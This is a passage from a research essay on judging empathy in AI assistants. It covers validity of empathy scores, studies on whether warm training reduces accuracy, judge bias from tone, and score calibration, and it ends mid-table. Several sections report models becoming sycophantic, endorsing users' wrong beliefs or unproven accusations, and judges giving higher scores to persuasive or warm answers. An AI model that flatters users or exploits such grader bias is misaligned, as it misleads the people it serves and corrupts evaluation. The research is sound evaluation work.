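Here R² is the share of the variance in experts' ratings on one question that their ratings on the framework's other questions can predict. A factor of 10 means that the other questions predict 90% of the variance. The factor was above 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. Reporting all nine Perceived Empathy scores therefore provides much less evidence than nine independent measures would.

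This overlap could mean that the questions capture one underlying quality, or it could be a halo effect, because the same expert answered all the questions about a given reply. A halo effect is more likely in Empathetic Dialogues, where the overlap extended to relevance and fluency, which are not parts of empathy.

Separate measures provide a harder test, because one rater's overall impression can't make them agree. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* uses six main empathy evaluators and a seventh, the GPT-2 warmth score, only for reference. The evaluators sometimes gave opposite results on whether a model had become more or less empathetic. After training that adapted its tone to the topic, a version of DeepSeek got lower scores from two of the six main evaluators and higher scores from the other four. After the same training, Qwen3-8B got lower scores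 from five of the six. A developer using only one of these evaluators could have concluded that the training made a model more empathetic or less, depending on which evaluator they chose.

Results for the parts of empathy also vary between settings. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports that a language model and people agreed most on interpretations in therapy transcripts (ICC 0.75) and least on emotional reactions (0.60). In the Reddit replies that Kumar and colleagues studied, human experts agreed with each other more on emotional reactions (median kappa 0.53) than on interpretations (0.29). Each comparison used only 50 texts, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

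Huang and colleagues found closer agreement, but only among AI models. Four models from different companies applied the same rubric to 74 conversations from ESConv, a collection of support chats between people. Claude's scores correlated with the other three models' scores at 0.75 to 0.85, and those three models' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.79. This suggests that the scores depend little on which model is the judge. It doesn't show that different measures of empathy agree, since all four models used one rubric, or that people would agree with the models, since AI judges often share the same errors.

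### Does the score differ from warmth and length?

The opposite test is discrimination, which checks whether a measure of empathy simply follows something else, such as warmth, length or general quality. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* includes such a test, the Empathy Preference Benchmark.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a detached one with similar length and content. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral reply. People then rated individual replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and nobody saw two replies to the same question. Each reply received three to five ratings, and the medians decided which reply in a pair was more empathetic. The table shows how often four of the evaluators chose the same reply as the people:

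| Evaluator | Empathetic or detached reply, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Trained classifier | 61% | 91% | 76% |
| Warmth score from GPT-2 | 51% | 12% | 31% |

The averages combine two tests with very different results. GPT-4o and Gemini almost always preferred the empathetic reply to a much shorter neutral one. When the replies were of similar length, GPT-4o agreed with people in only 57% of pairs and Gemini in 60%. On everyday questions, GPT-4o agreed with people in only 50%. The figures for similar-length replies are probably slightly too low, because the benchmark counts near-ties as disagreements, and ratings in whole points produce many ties.

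The 31% for the warmth score is not good evidence that empathy and warmth are different things, because the score barely measures warmth. Among a few test phrases in the paper, "Just OK." scored highest, at 0.187. The longest reply, which expressed sympathy and offered to listen, scored lowest, at 0.091. The score seems to fall as a reply gets longer, which would explain why it matched people's judgments on only 12% of pairs with a short neutral reply. It matched them on about half of the pairs where the replies were similar in length.

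The benchmark also can't separate empathy from warmth, because its detached replies are meant to sound colder as well as less empathetic. A better test would compare a cheerful reply that misunderstands the person with a plain one that understands them well. The phone company could write such a pair, for example "You've got this! Sending you so much love today!" and "You've had enough phone calls this week, so we'll do this without one." If the empathy judge preferred the cheerful reply, its score would mostly reflect warmth, as the scores of Meta's love judge did.

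Human raters also tend to give longer replies higher empathy ratings, whatever the replies contain, according to research reviewed in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Their ratings therefore aren't a clean standard unless the replies being compared are similar in length.

### Comfort and agreement

A reply can also comfort someone by agreeing with them when it shouldn't. Suppose the bereaved customer adds, "Your last agent hung up on me on purpose." The assistant could reply, "I'm sorry. Being cut off in a week like this must have hurt," or "I'm sorry. He clearly didn't care about you." Both replies express concern, but the second also treats an unproven accusation as fact.

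Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured the difference in 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored each reply on nine behaviours. A factor analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, sorted the nine into three groups. The last two columns show how the friend and therapist instructions changed the scores, in standard deviations:

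| Factor | Behaviours it combines | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming, affirming the person's worth | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offering other interpretations, explaining psychological patterns, gently questioning blame | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the person's account of motives or blame, raising the emotional intensity | +0.21 | −0.10 |

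Soothe is the closest of the three to what most empathy rubrics measure. Its correlation with Endorse was 0.04, so a high Soothe score gives almost no information about whether a reply takes the user's side too readily. The correlation may be low partly because the rubric instructs the judges to treat feelings and facts separately. A judge asked for one overall empathy score has no such instruction and might well give higher scores to replies that agree with the user.

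Response length also affects this comparison. After Chi and colleagues adjusted for it, the difference in Soothe between the friend and the therapist was no longer reliable, while the difference in Endorse grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations. A developer who compared the two versions on comfort alone might have mainly measured their difference in length.

Ordinary raters often missed endorsement. Chi and colleagues asked 94 adults to look for the same behaviours, with about three people rating each reply. Two clinically trained raters had both marked 30 cases of endorsement, and the adults detected 18 of them (60%) by majority vote. For soothing behaviours, the rate was 86%. The adults rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

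The AI judges did better, with weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 for Endorse against the average of the two trained raters. The trained raters agreed with each other much less on Endorse (0.40) than on Soothe (0.80), so even people with clinical training find it hard to tell when support becomes endorsement. Endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether the replies affected anyone's wellbeing, so the harm from endorsement is plausible but unproven.

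### Does it predict what the person reports?

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the rubric. For empathy, the obvious outcome is whether the person who asked for support felt understood.

In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their problems (the support-seekers) also rated the replies they received, using six of the nine questions. The median weighted kappa between the support-seekers and the experts was 0.11, barely better than chance. Between the support-seekers and the crowdworkers, it was 0.33.

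Kumar and colleagues suggest that the higher figure may be misleading. Support-seekers and crowdworkers may both give generous ratings because it seems polite to appreciate someone's effort. Both groups' ratings would then be too high, and would look similar even if the groups noticed different things. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture. The experts may also have applied professional standards that mattered little to the people who wanted support.

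A difference in strictness lowers weighted kappa even when two groups rank the replies alike, so it's hard to choose between these explanations using kappa alone. A rank correlation would help. Until this is settled, agreement with experts can't replace a check with users. Gemini's scores were closer to the experts' than to the crowd's, so they may match the support-seekers' ratings poorly too, although agreement with one group doesn't determine agreement with another.

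Huang and colleagues also compared their AI judges with ratings by the participants in the ESConv chats. In 64 conversations, the rank correlation was about 0.40. The participants gave many identical high ratings, and Kendall's tau, which handles such ties better, was only 0.15. A rank correlation of 0.40 would normally correspond to a tau of about 0.27. The ratings also appear to be the supporters' scores for the relevance of their own replies, so they don't show whether the other person felt understood.

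Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't validate their scores against people. They argue that people agree too little about such conversations to provide a stable standard, with correlations of around 0.45 between raters. This low agreement is a good reason to distrust any single outside rater, but a weaker reason to do without reports from the people seeking support, who know best whether they felt understood. A developer can average many of these reports to reduce the noise.

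Even a judge that predicted people's first reactions well could miss how they feel later. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 people rated replies by human writers and three language models. They liked the AI replies, but these tended to follow a template. Each person rated only four to eight replies, while a regular user of one assistant might read the same formula every day. An AI judge that scores one reply at a time can't detect this repetition.

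### The case for using the scores anyway

The best argument for empathy scores is that wording is the part of empathy a developer can change. The phone company can't give its assistant feelings or control how a grieving customer reacts, but it can make the assistant acknowledge her loss and avoid playing it down. A judge that reads only the text is suited to assessing whether it does.

*Reading between the lines* (2026), a study of how well people and language models recognise emotions, concludes that the meaning of the words alone can be enough to judge emotions accurately. Expert standards for empathic wording also aren't arbitrary, since Kumar and colleagues' study of practice with language models found that participants reliably recognised replies that met these standards as expressing more empathy. This finding is better evidence for the scores than the kappa of 0.11, but people can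 recognise empathy in a reply without feeling understood by it.

The label effect also matters less when a developer compares versions of one assistant. People may feel less understood by any reply they know comes from an AI, but that applies to every version. The effect matters much more when someone uses the scores to claim that an AI is more empathetic than a human adviser.

AI judges can provide information that users' ratings don't. In the study by Chi and colleagues, people rated the friend and therapist versions as similarly helpful, but the AI judges detected more endorsement in the friend version. Huang and colleagues used a judge to score advice restraint specifically, and found a drop in GPT-5's restraint that user satisfaction ratings alone could have missed.

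These successes all come from narrow questions, so they don't justify a single score labelled "empathy". Matthew Groh, one of the researchers who compared experts and AI judges, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that AI judges "are only as reliable as the framework is". The phone company would do better to report whether its assistant acknowledges the customer's loss, dismisses her feelings or endorses accusations it can't check. It could also test the judge on pairs of replies of similar length, and ask a sample of customers whether they felt understood.

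## Can separate judges show whether empathy costs truthfulness?

Suppose the phone company trains its assistant to be more empathetic, and the empathy score rises while the truthfulness score falls. This could be because greater empathy makes the assistant less truthful, because the training damaged the model in a way unrelated to tone, or because the new tone influenced the judges. Researchers disagree about how much damage training alone causes, and they have only partly tested how tone affects judges.

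### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, make the main case that warmth can make models less truthful. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and extends their 2025 preprint. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in the style of a close, supportive friend without changing its content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies.

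They measured warmth with the GPT-2 warmth score, which compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". That score agreed poorly with people in the Empathy Preference Benchmark, but the *Nature* version adds a human check, in which people also perceived the trained models' replies as warmer.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors by asking the models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. After warm training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief.

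These averages hide large differences between models, as figures from the Ibrahim and colleagues preprint show:

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a wrong belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | +13.0 | +5.2 | +15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.8 | +11.5 | +4.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +9.7 | +20.8 | +13.2 | +27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | +15.1 | +9.2 | +13.4 | +13.9 |
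| GPT-4o | +4.1 | +2.3 | +6.8 | +6.9 |

Each figure is the rise in errors, in percentage points. When users expressed sadness, the rise from warm training was much larger for three models but smaller for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract holds only for some models in some conditions.

### Ruling out other causes

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other causes of the extra errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

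The most informative control was cold training, in which three of the models also learned from the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

However, cold training can itself change accuracy. In the preprint, it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%. If concise, direct answers improve accuracy, the gap between warm and cold models overstates how much accuracy warmth loses compared with an ordinary tone. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They did not cold-train Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

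Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Ibrahim and colleagues left them out of the error rates except on conspiracy theories. Llama-70B refused to answer medical questions 633 times before warm training and 50 times after it. If it had been refusing the hardest questions, some of its new errors would be on questions it previously refused. This can't explain the whole effect, because Mistral-Small refused slightly more medical questions after warm training.

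Asking for warmth in a prompt, rather than training for it, had weaker and less consistent effects. On plain questions in the preprint, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points but raised Llama-70B's by 4.4.

### Training on the same conversations without the warmth

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Letian Shi, Kanwal Mehreen and colleagues added a control that the earlier study lacked by training models on the original ChatGPT replies, with no change of tone. They also made a warm version of the replies, using the rewriting instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues, and an adaptive version that was warm only where the topic called for it. Each version contained 15,870 conversations.

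The table shows how scores changed compared with the untrained models. Accuracy and honesty scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: no tone change | Llama-3.1-8B: warm | Qwen3-8B: no tone change | Qwen3-8B: warm | DeepSeek-R1 (8B): no tone change | DeepSeek-R1 (8B): warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
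| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Empathy (CounselBench) | −0.22 | +0.81 | −0.91 | +0.05 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

In all three models, training without a change of tone lowered TruthfulQA scores at least as much as warm training did. A developer who tested only the warm version of Llama would have blamed warmth for a drop that also occurred without it.

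Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tasks a model is later given. The training data were long conversations, while most of the tests use single questions, so they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests. Warm training on this set lowered Llama's mathematics score by only 0.01 and did not lower its TruthfulQA score.

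But this training also raised Llama's empathy score by only 0.14, compared with 0.81 before, so it may have done less damage partly because it changed the model less. Some examples also came from the training portions of the same tests, which would help keep its test scores up whatever tone it used.

These results also offer some evidence that warmth reduces honesty. Belief honesty fell in all three models after the task-matched warm training, by 0.23 for Llama, 0.09 for Qwen and 0.13 for DeepSeek. With adaptive tone, it fell by 0.08 for Llama and 0.06 for DeepSeek but rose by 0.20 for Qwen. Both versions used the same user messages, but the adaptive version was firm with mistaken users, so its answers may have differed in content as well as tone.

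### Rewarding empathy directly

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. A judge scored how well the model understood the user's feelings, how warmly it replied and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is low if any of them is low. A smaller part of the reward covered general quality, including whether the answer looked accurate, but the judge had no correct answer to compare it with.

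After training, the empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Trivia accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and belief honesty from 0.26 to 0.20, while TruthfulQA accuracy stayed at 0.77. This was one run with one model, without a comparison run using a different reward, so the losses may come from the empathy reward or from this kind of training in general.

### When the user is emotional

Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test whether a user's emotions affect a model's accuracy. They took 1,664 questions from ten tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence either before or after each one. This gave 13,312 emotional versions with the same correct answers as the originals. They tested Llama, DeepSeek and the task-matched warm and adaptive versions of each.

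Emotional sentences made all six models more honest about their beliefs, by 0.05 to 0.24, but made five of them less accurate in medical reasoning. The untrained Llama's accuracy fell the most, from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Llama scored 0.42 when the emotional sentence came before the medical question and 0.17 when it came after.

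Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm training reduced accuracy more, on average, when users expressed sadness. EMOFACT does not show this pattern for medical reasoning in Llama, where accuracy fell by 0.04 in the warm version and by 0.14 in the untrained one. However, the warm version's task-matched training had included medical questions.

EMOFACT also varies the user's tone rather than the assistant's, so it can show whether a grieving customer gets worse answers, but not whether a judge scores the same answer differently when it is warmly worded.

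### What each side has shown

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a common way of training models to be warmer can lead to more errors, and that training them to be colder on the same conversations usually doesn't. Shi and colleagues showed that such training can damage small models even without a change in tone. A fall in accuracy after warm training therefore doesn't by itself show that warmth caused it.

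The results of Shi and colleagues don't show that warmth is free, for several reasons:

- Their versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues used free-text answers. A model has little opportunity to soften a correction when it only has to pick an option.
- Their test of sycophancy used questions of opinion, and the untrained models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time. There was little room for warm training to make this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models endorse wrong facts.
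- Their training was heavier. The models processed 15,870 conversations once at twice the learning rate, while the open-weight models in the earlier study processed 1,617 conversations twice. Heavier training may cause more damage of its own.
- The warm replies had been through a rewrite and the control replies had not. If rewriting also improved the replies in other ways, it could hide part of the cost of warmth.

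Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their *Nature* paper came out about six months before the criticism, and its main addition on this point was a cold version of GPT-4o. A better test would use one model to rewrite the same conversations in warm, neutral and cold styles, then train large and small models on each style. The trained models would answer in free text, and some of the users would be sad or mistaken.

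### Which judge errors cancel

Both groups compare scores before and after training, so a judge's constant offset drops out:

change in score = change in quality + (offset after training − offset before training)

This works only if the judge and its prompt stay the same. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested how the tone of the instructions affects models that judge search results. The effect on rankings was tiny for every judge, with an average change of at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but DeepSeek became stricter when the instructions were extremely polite or extremely impolite. A developer who reworded the prompt between the two measurements could therefore mistake a stricter judge for a worse assistant.

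A narrow spread of scores or a ceiling on them doesn't cancel out, so either can still make a gain look too small. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.73 out of 5 when prompted for extreme empathy, so its average could rise by at most 0.27, however much its replies improved.

Right-or-wrong verdicts shrink real changes in a similar way, because a judge makes mistakes in both directions:

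observed accuracy = true accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and 3% of those they considered incorrect. If true accuracy fell from 72% to 62% between two versions of a model, this judge would show a fall of about 8 points instead of 10, even if it wasn't biased towards either version.

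A more serious error occurs if the new tone changes the judge's behaviour. Suppose the same judge accepts 10% of wrong answers when they are warmly worded. The observed fall would then be only 5.6 points, hiding almost half of the real loss. If warmth made the judge stricter instead, the loss would look too large.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), judges gave higher scores to mathematical solutions that contained persuasive language, even though these solutions were no more correct. Persuasion and warmth aren't the same, but a reassuring tone may also raise an answer's score for correctness without making it more correct.

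The human check of GPT-4o, the truthfulness judge in the study of warm training, included answers from models at different levels of warmth. But Ibrahim and colleagues report agreement only for the whole sample, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o made different mistakes on answers from warm and original models. The judge's marking rule might also favour longer answers, because an answer counts as correct if any part of it matches the key. Warm answers were shorter, although length explained little of the difference in errors.

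Scoring without an AI judge avoids some of these problems. Shi and colleagues scored TruthfulQA by checking which option the model chose, so a kind tone could not have influenced the score. For trivia, they required an exact match with the correct answer. This can penalise a warm model for phrasing a correct answer differently, so part of a fall in trivia scores may be due to wording.

### Why there is no rate of exchange

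Warm training raised Llama's empathy score by 0.81 and lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy by 0.09. Dividing one by the other suggests that each point of empathy costs about 11 percentage points of accuracy. But the same model gives very different answers depending on how it is made warmer:

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Change in empathy (1 to 5) | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
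| Training on conversations, no tone change | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Training on conversations, warm | +0.81 | −0.09 |
| Task-matched training, warm | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Prompt for moderate empathy | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| Prompt for extreme empathy | +1.21 | −0.07 |
| Warmth prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues | +1.19 | −0.16 |
| Prompt that puts accuracy before warmth | +0.31 | +0.06 |

The last four rows come from tests in which only the prompt changed. Two prompts raised empathy by about the same amount, but one lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the other. The prompt that put accuracy first improved both scores.

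The apparent loss of accuracy per point of empathy also depends on the baseline. Compared with the version trained on the same conversations without a change of tone, the warm version gained 1.03 points of empathy and lost no accuracy on TruthfulQA. The loss per point is then zero instead of 11 percentage points.

Even if each point of empathy always came with the same loss of accuracy, the size of that loss would depend on the judge, since the points are on GPT-4o's scale. The empathy and accuracy scores also come from different questions, so they don't show whether the replies that became more empathetic were the ones that became less accurate. How much accuracy a developer should give up is a separate decision about how to weight the scores, since 9 extra errors in 100 could be trivial in a quiz but unacceptable in medical advice.

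### A crossed test of tone and facts

To find out whether tone influences the truthfulness judge, or facts influence the empathy judge, a developer can vary tone and facts separately. For the phone company, that requires four versions of a reply:

| | Correct fact | Wrong fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tone | "Upload the certificate on the Accounts page." | "Upload the certificate on the Billing page." |
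| Warm tone | "I'm so sorry about your mother. Upload the certificate on the Accounts page whenever you feel ready." | "I'm so sorry about your mother. Upload the certificate on the Billing page whenever you feel ready." |

The truthfulness score should differ between correct and wrong replies but not between plain and warm ones, and the empathy score should do the opposite. The most useful comparison for the dispute about warm training is how often the truthfulness judge accepts wrong replies in each tone. If it accepts 5% of the plain ones and 15% of the warm ones, the warm tone is making it miss errors.

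The facts need to have little emotional weight. People might reasonably find a promise to close the account in two days more empathetic than a promise to close it in ten, because the shorter wait is more comforting. People should also check that each pair differs only as intended, because a model asked to change the tone may also change the facts.

Several studies have run or prepared parts of this test. The Empathy Preference Benchmark of Shi and colleagues pairs empathetic replies with detached ones. In one pair, both replies correctly tell a gardener that 90 geraniums and 50 petunias make 140 flowers, but only one is encouraging. Shi and colleagues have so far used these pairs only to test empathy evaluators, but a developer could give the same pairs to a truthfulness judge and see whether it rates the empathetic reply higher.

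*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a method that would work for the opposite arm, where replies share a style but give different answers. A model first answers a question in its own words, then puts two given answers into that style. The two replies must be identical except for the answer. The method was designed for a study of language bias, but it would also suit warm replies.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tests how judges respond to correctness and to formatting, rather than warmth. Judges compare correct answers with invented ones, and compare the same correct answer with and without a bullet point. The correctness comparison shows the answers in both orders, but the formatting comparison always uses the same order, so a judge that favours the first answer could distort the result. A test of warmth should use both orders in every comparison.

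The closest test with real messages is about the writer more than the judge. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, had language models make doctors' replies more empathetic while keeping the medical content. They used 163 exchanges with patients who had had prostate surgery. One judge compared the empathy of the replies and could declare a tie. A separate procedure listed the medical facts in each reply, leaving out expressions of sympathy, and computed two scores:

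- Fact-recall = share of the original reply's facts that the edited reply keeps
- Fact-precision = share of the edited reply's facts that the original reply supports

Suppose a plain reply from the phone company contains four facts, and the warm version keeps three but changes the fourth from "ten days" to "two days". Both scores would be 75%. They measure faithfulness to the original reply, so an error already in that reply would not lower either score.

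Luo and colleagues found that edited replies seemed significantly more empathetic and preserved the facts better than replies written entirely by a model. The first editing prompt sometimes introduced errors and speculation, so the researchers added stricter rules. This shows that a model can add empathy without much loss of accuracy when it has a correct text to work from. It doesn't show whether warmer wording would mislead a truthfulness judge, because testing that requires comparing warm and plain replies that contain the same errors.

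A developer can also ask a judge to report tone and facts separately. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a judge received the correct interpretation of a dataset alongside each of 480 analyses. It set one flag if the conclusion was wrong and another if the conclusion was right but the language was too positive or negative. These instructions tell the judge to separate tone from facts, but only a crossed test can show how well it does so. The phone company could run one by writing the four versions for a few hundred customer questions and checking the facts against its own policies.

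## How can scores from different judges be put on a common scale?

Developers can make scores from different judges comparable through score calibration. They start with an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with trusted human scores. Each judge scores the same answers, and the developers compare its scores with the human scores to work out a rule for converting its future scores.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) distinguishes three aims for converting scores: the right average, the right score for each answer, and the right distribution of scores. A conversion can achieve one of these and miss another. If a developer replaced every empathy score with the human average of 4.0, the average would be correct, but nobody could use the scores to find a cold reply.

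### Matching mean and spread

The simplest correction subtracts the average gap between the judge and the human raters. A slightly more flexible one also corrects the spread, measured by the standard deviation (SD):

mapped score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge's mean)

Suppose an empathy judge scores each reply several times and averages the results. Its scores for the anchor replies have a mean of 4.7 and an SD of 0.4, while people's scores have a mean of 4.0 and an SD of 0.9. If the judge gives a new reply 4.9, the mapped score is:

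4.0 + (0.9 / 0.4) × (4.9 − 4.7) = 4.45

The reply was half an SD above the judge's mean, so its converted score is half an SD above the human mean. A 4 from this judge becomes 2.4. A 5 becomes 4.7, so no reply can get full marks any more. A 3 becomes 0.2, which the developer would have to raise to 1.

This method assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape and that the judge ranks replies roughly as people do. If the judge is noisy, the method stretches its random errors along with the real differences, here by a factor of 2.25. A regression line avoids this by multiplying the slope by the correlation between the judge and the human raters. With a correlation of 0.5, a judge's score of 4.9 would become 4.2 instead of 4.45. Regression better predicts the score people would give a single reply, but the mapped scores cluster more tightly around the mean than people's scores do.

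A developer can convert a system's average score directly with either kind of straight line, but has to convert each score before averaging if the map is curved.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a curve that can bend but never goes down. The developer averages the human scores at each level of the judge's score, then merges neighbouring levels wherever the human average falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose people give an average of 3.4 to replies that the judge scored 3, and 3.0 to an equal number that it scored 4. The two levels merge, and both judge scores become 3.2.

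The method's only assumption about shape is that a higher judge score never goes with a lower human average. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that it also preserves the human average on the anchor set exactly. Its weakness is that merging score levels removes distinctions between answers, and with a weak judge every level can merge into one.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration in Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which of ten judges will be reliable on a given text and averages the scores of the best ones. The study calibrated each judge separately on each dataset and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the jury's ranking matched human scores. With calibration, tau rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for whether answers were supported by their sources, and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for whether summaries were complete. Both changes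 are about as large as the normal variation between runs, so neither shows a clear effect.

The results for single judges varied more. On one set of summaries, calibration lowered tau for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.62 to 0.54 because many 5s became 4s. On one set of answers, five of the ten judges each gave every answer the same score after calibration. These five had ranked the answers poorly before calibration, with tau at 0.32 or below, so the method mostly made an existing weakness easier to see.

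### Quantile matching

Quantile matching converts a judge's score to the human score with the same percentile. If 30% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, a 4 becomes the score that 30% of human scores don't exceed:

mapped score = human score at the percentile of the judge's score

The developer needs only the two distributions, not pairs of judge and human scores for the same answers. But even a judge that scored at random would end up with a distribution that matches the human one. The method therefore assumes that the judge already ranks answers well, which the developer has to check separately with paired scores.

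*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with 1-to-5 scales. Four judges, from GPT-5 to the much smaller Qwen3-30B, gave about 62,600 scores, and the researchers held back 30% of the data for testing. Their version of quantile matching updates the two distributions after each new anchor. It reduced the typical error on a single answer by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised the share of exact matches with human scores from about 42% to 55%.

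Quantile matching ranked first overall. It came first in 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure according to the results table, but in 11 according to the paper's conclusion. On single answers its error was 0.53, just behind the 0.52 of a method that averages the human scores of the anchors with the nearest judge scores. A regression line had an error of 0.55 and isotonic regression 0.57. Quantile matching was clearly better than these methods at reproducing the distribution of human scores. Isotonic regression bunches scores near the mean, which left their distribution 9% further from the human one than with no calibration.

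None of the methods improved the judges' rankings. The median rank correlation with people stayed at 0.494 after calibration. Calibration can still make a cheaper judge more useful, because some of its extra error is only a difference in scale. The gap in error between GPT-5 and the small model GPT-OSS-20b shrank from about 0.14 points to 0.02. But the gap grew for the smallest Qwen model, possibly because up to 20% of its outputs were unreadable.

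### Ties at the top of the scale

No map from scores to scores can separate answers that all received a 5. Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same replies as follows:

| Score | Share of the judge's scores | Share of people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 70% | 40% |

Quantile matching turns the judge's 3s into 2s and its 4s into 3s, while its 5s stay at 5. No reply gets a 4, although people gave 30% of replies that score, and the average is 4.3 instead of the 4.0 that people gave. If the judge's ranking is otherwise perfect, isotonic regression turns every 5 into 4.57. That corrects the average but still doesn't separate the replies that people scored 4 from those they scored 5. The same problem would make calibration nearly useless for o4-mini's safety scores, at least 96.7% of which were 5s.

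The developer needs more information about the tied replies, which a harder rubric or a finer scale may provide. With some judges, the developer can also see the probability of each score. If a judge gives one reply a 95% chance of a 5 and a 5% chance of a 4, and another reply 60% and 40%, the expected scores are 4.95 and 4.60. Subasic and colleagues tested a version of quantile matching that uses these probabilities. This version matched the human distribution slightly better than the ordinary one and had the same error on individual answers.

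The mapping can also use a property of the answer, such as its length. Landesberg and Narayan first predict the human score from the judge's score and the answer's length together, then apply isotonic regression to that prediction. In their experiments, this improved rankings because the judges favoured long answers regardless of quality. Two replies that a judge scores 5 can then get different mapped scores because their lengths differ, so the developer should check that the relationship between length and human scores holds for new replies.

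### Optimal transport and the choice of anchors

Optimal transport turns one distribution of scores into another while moving the scores as little as possible. For scores on a single scale, the unrestricted solution is quantile matching. A more restricted version uses the straight-line adjustment that brings the judge's distribution closest to the human one. This needs fewer anchors but can't correct a difference in shape.

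Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested this approach on recorded conversations between strangers, who had talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how well it went. The judges scored the success of each conversation from 0 to 10. The researchers compared random anchor sets with chosen ones. To choose a set, they searched 1,000 candidates for the one that worked best for the other judges, leaving out the judge they were about to test. The table shows the remaining distance between the judges' distributions and the human one:

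| Method | 8 anchors: random | 8 anchors: chosen | 32 anchors: random | 32 anchors: chosen | 128 anchors: random | 128 anchors: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
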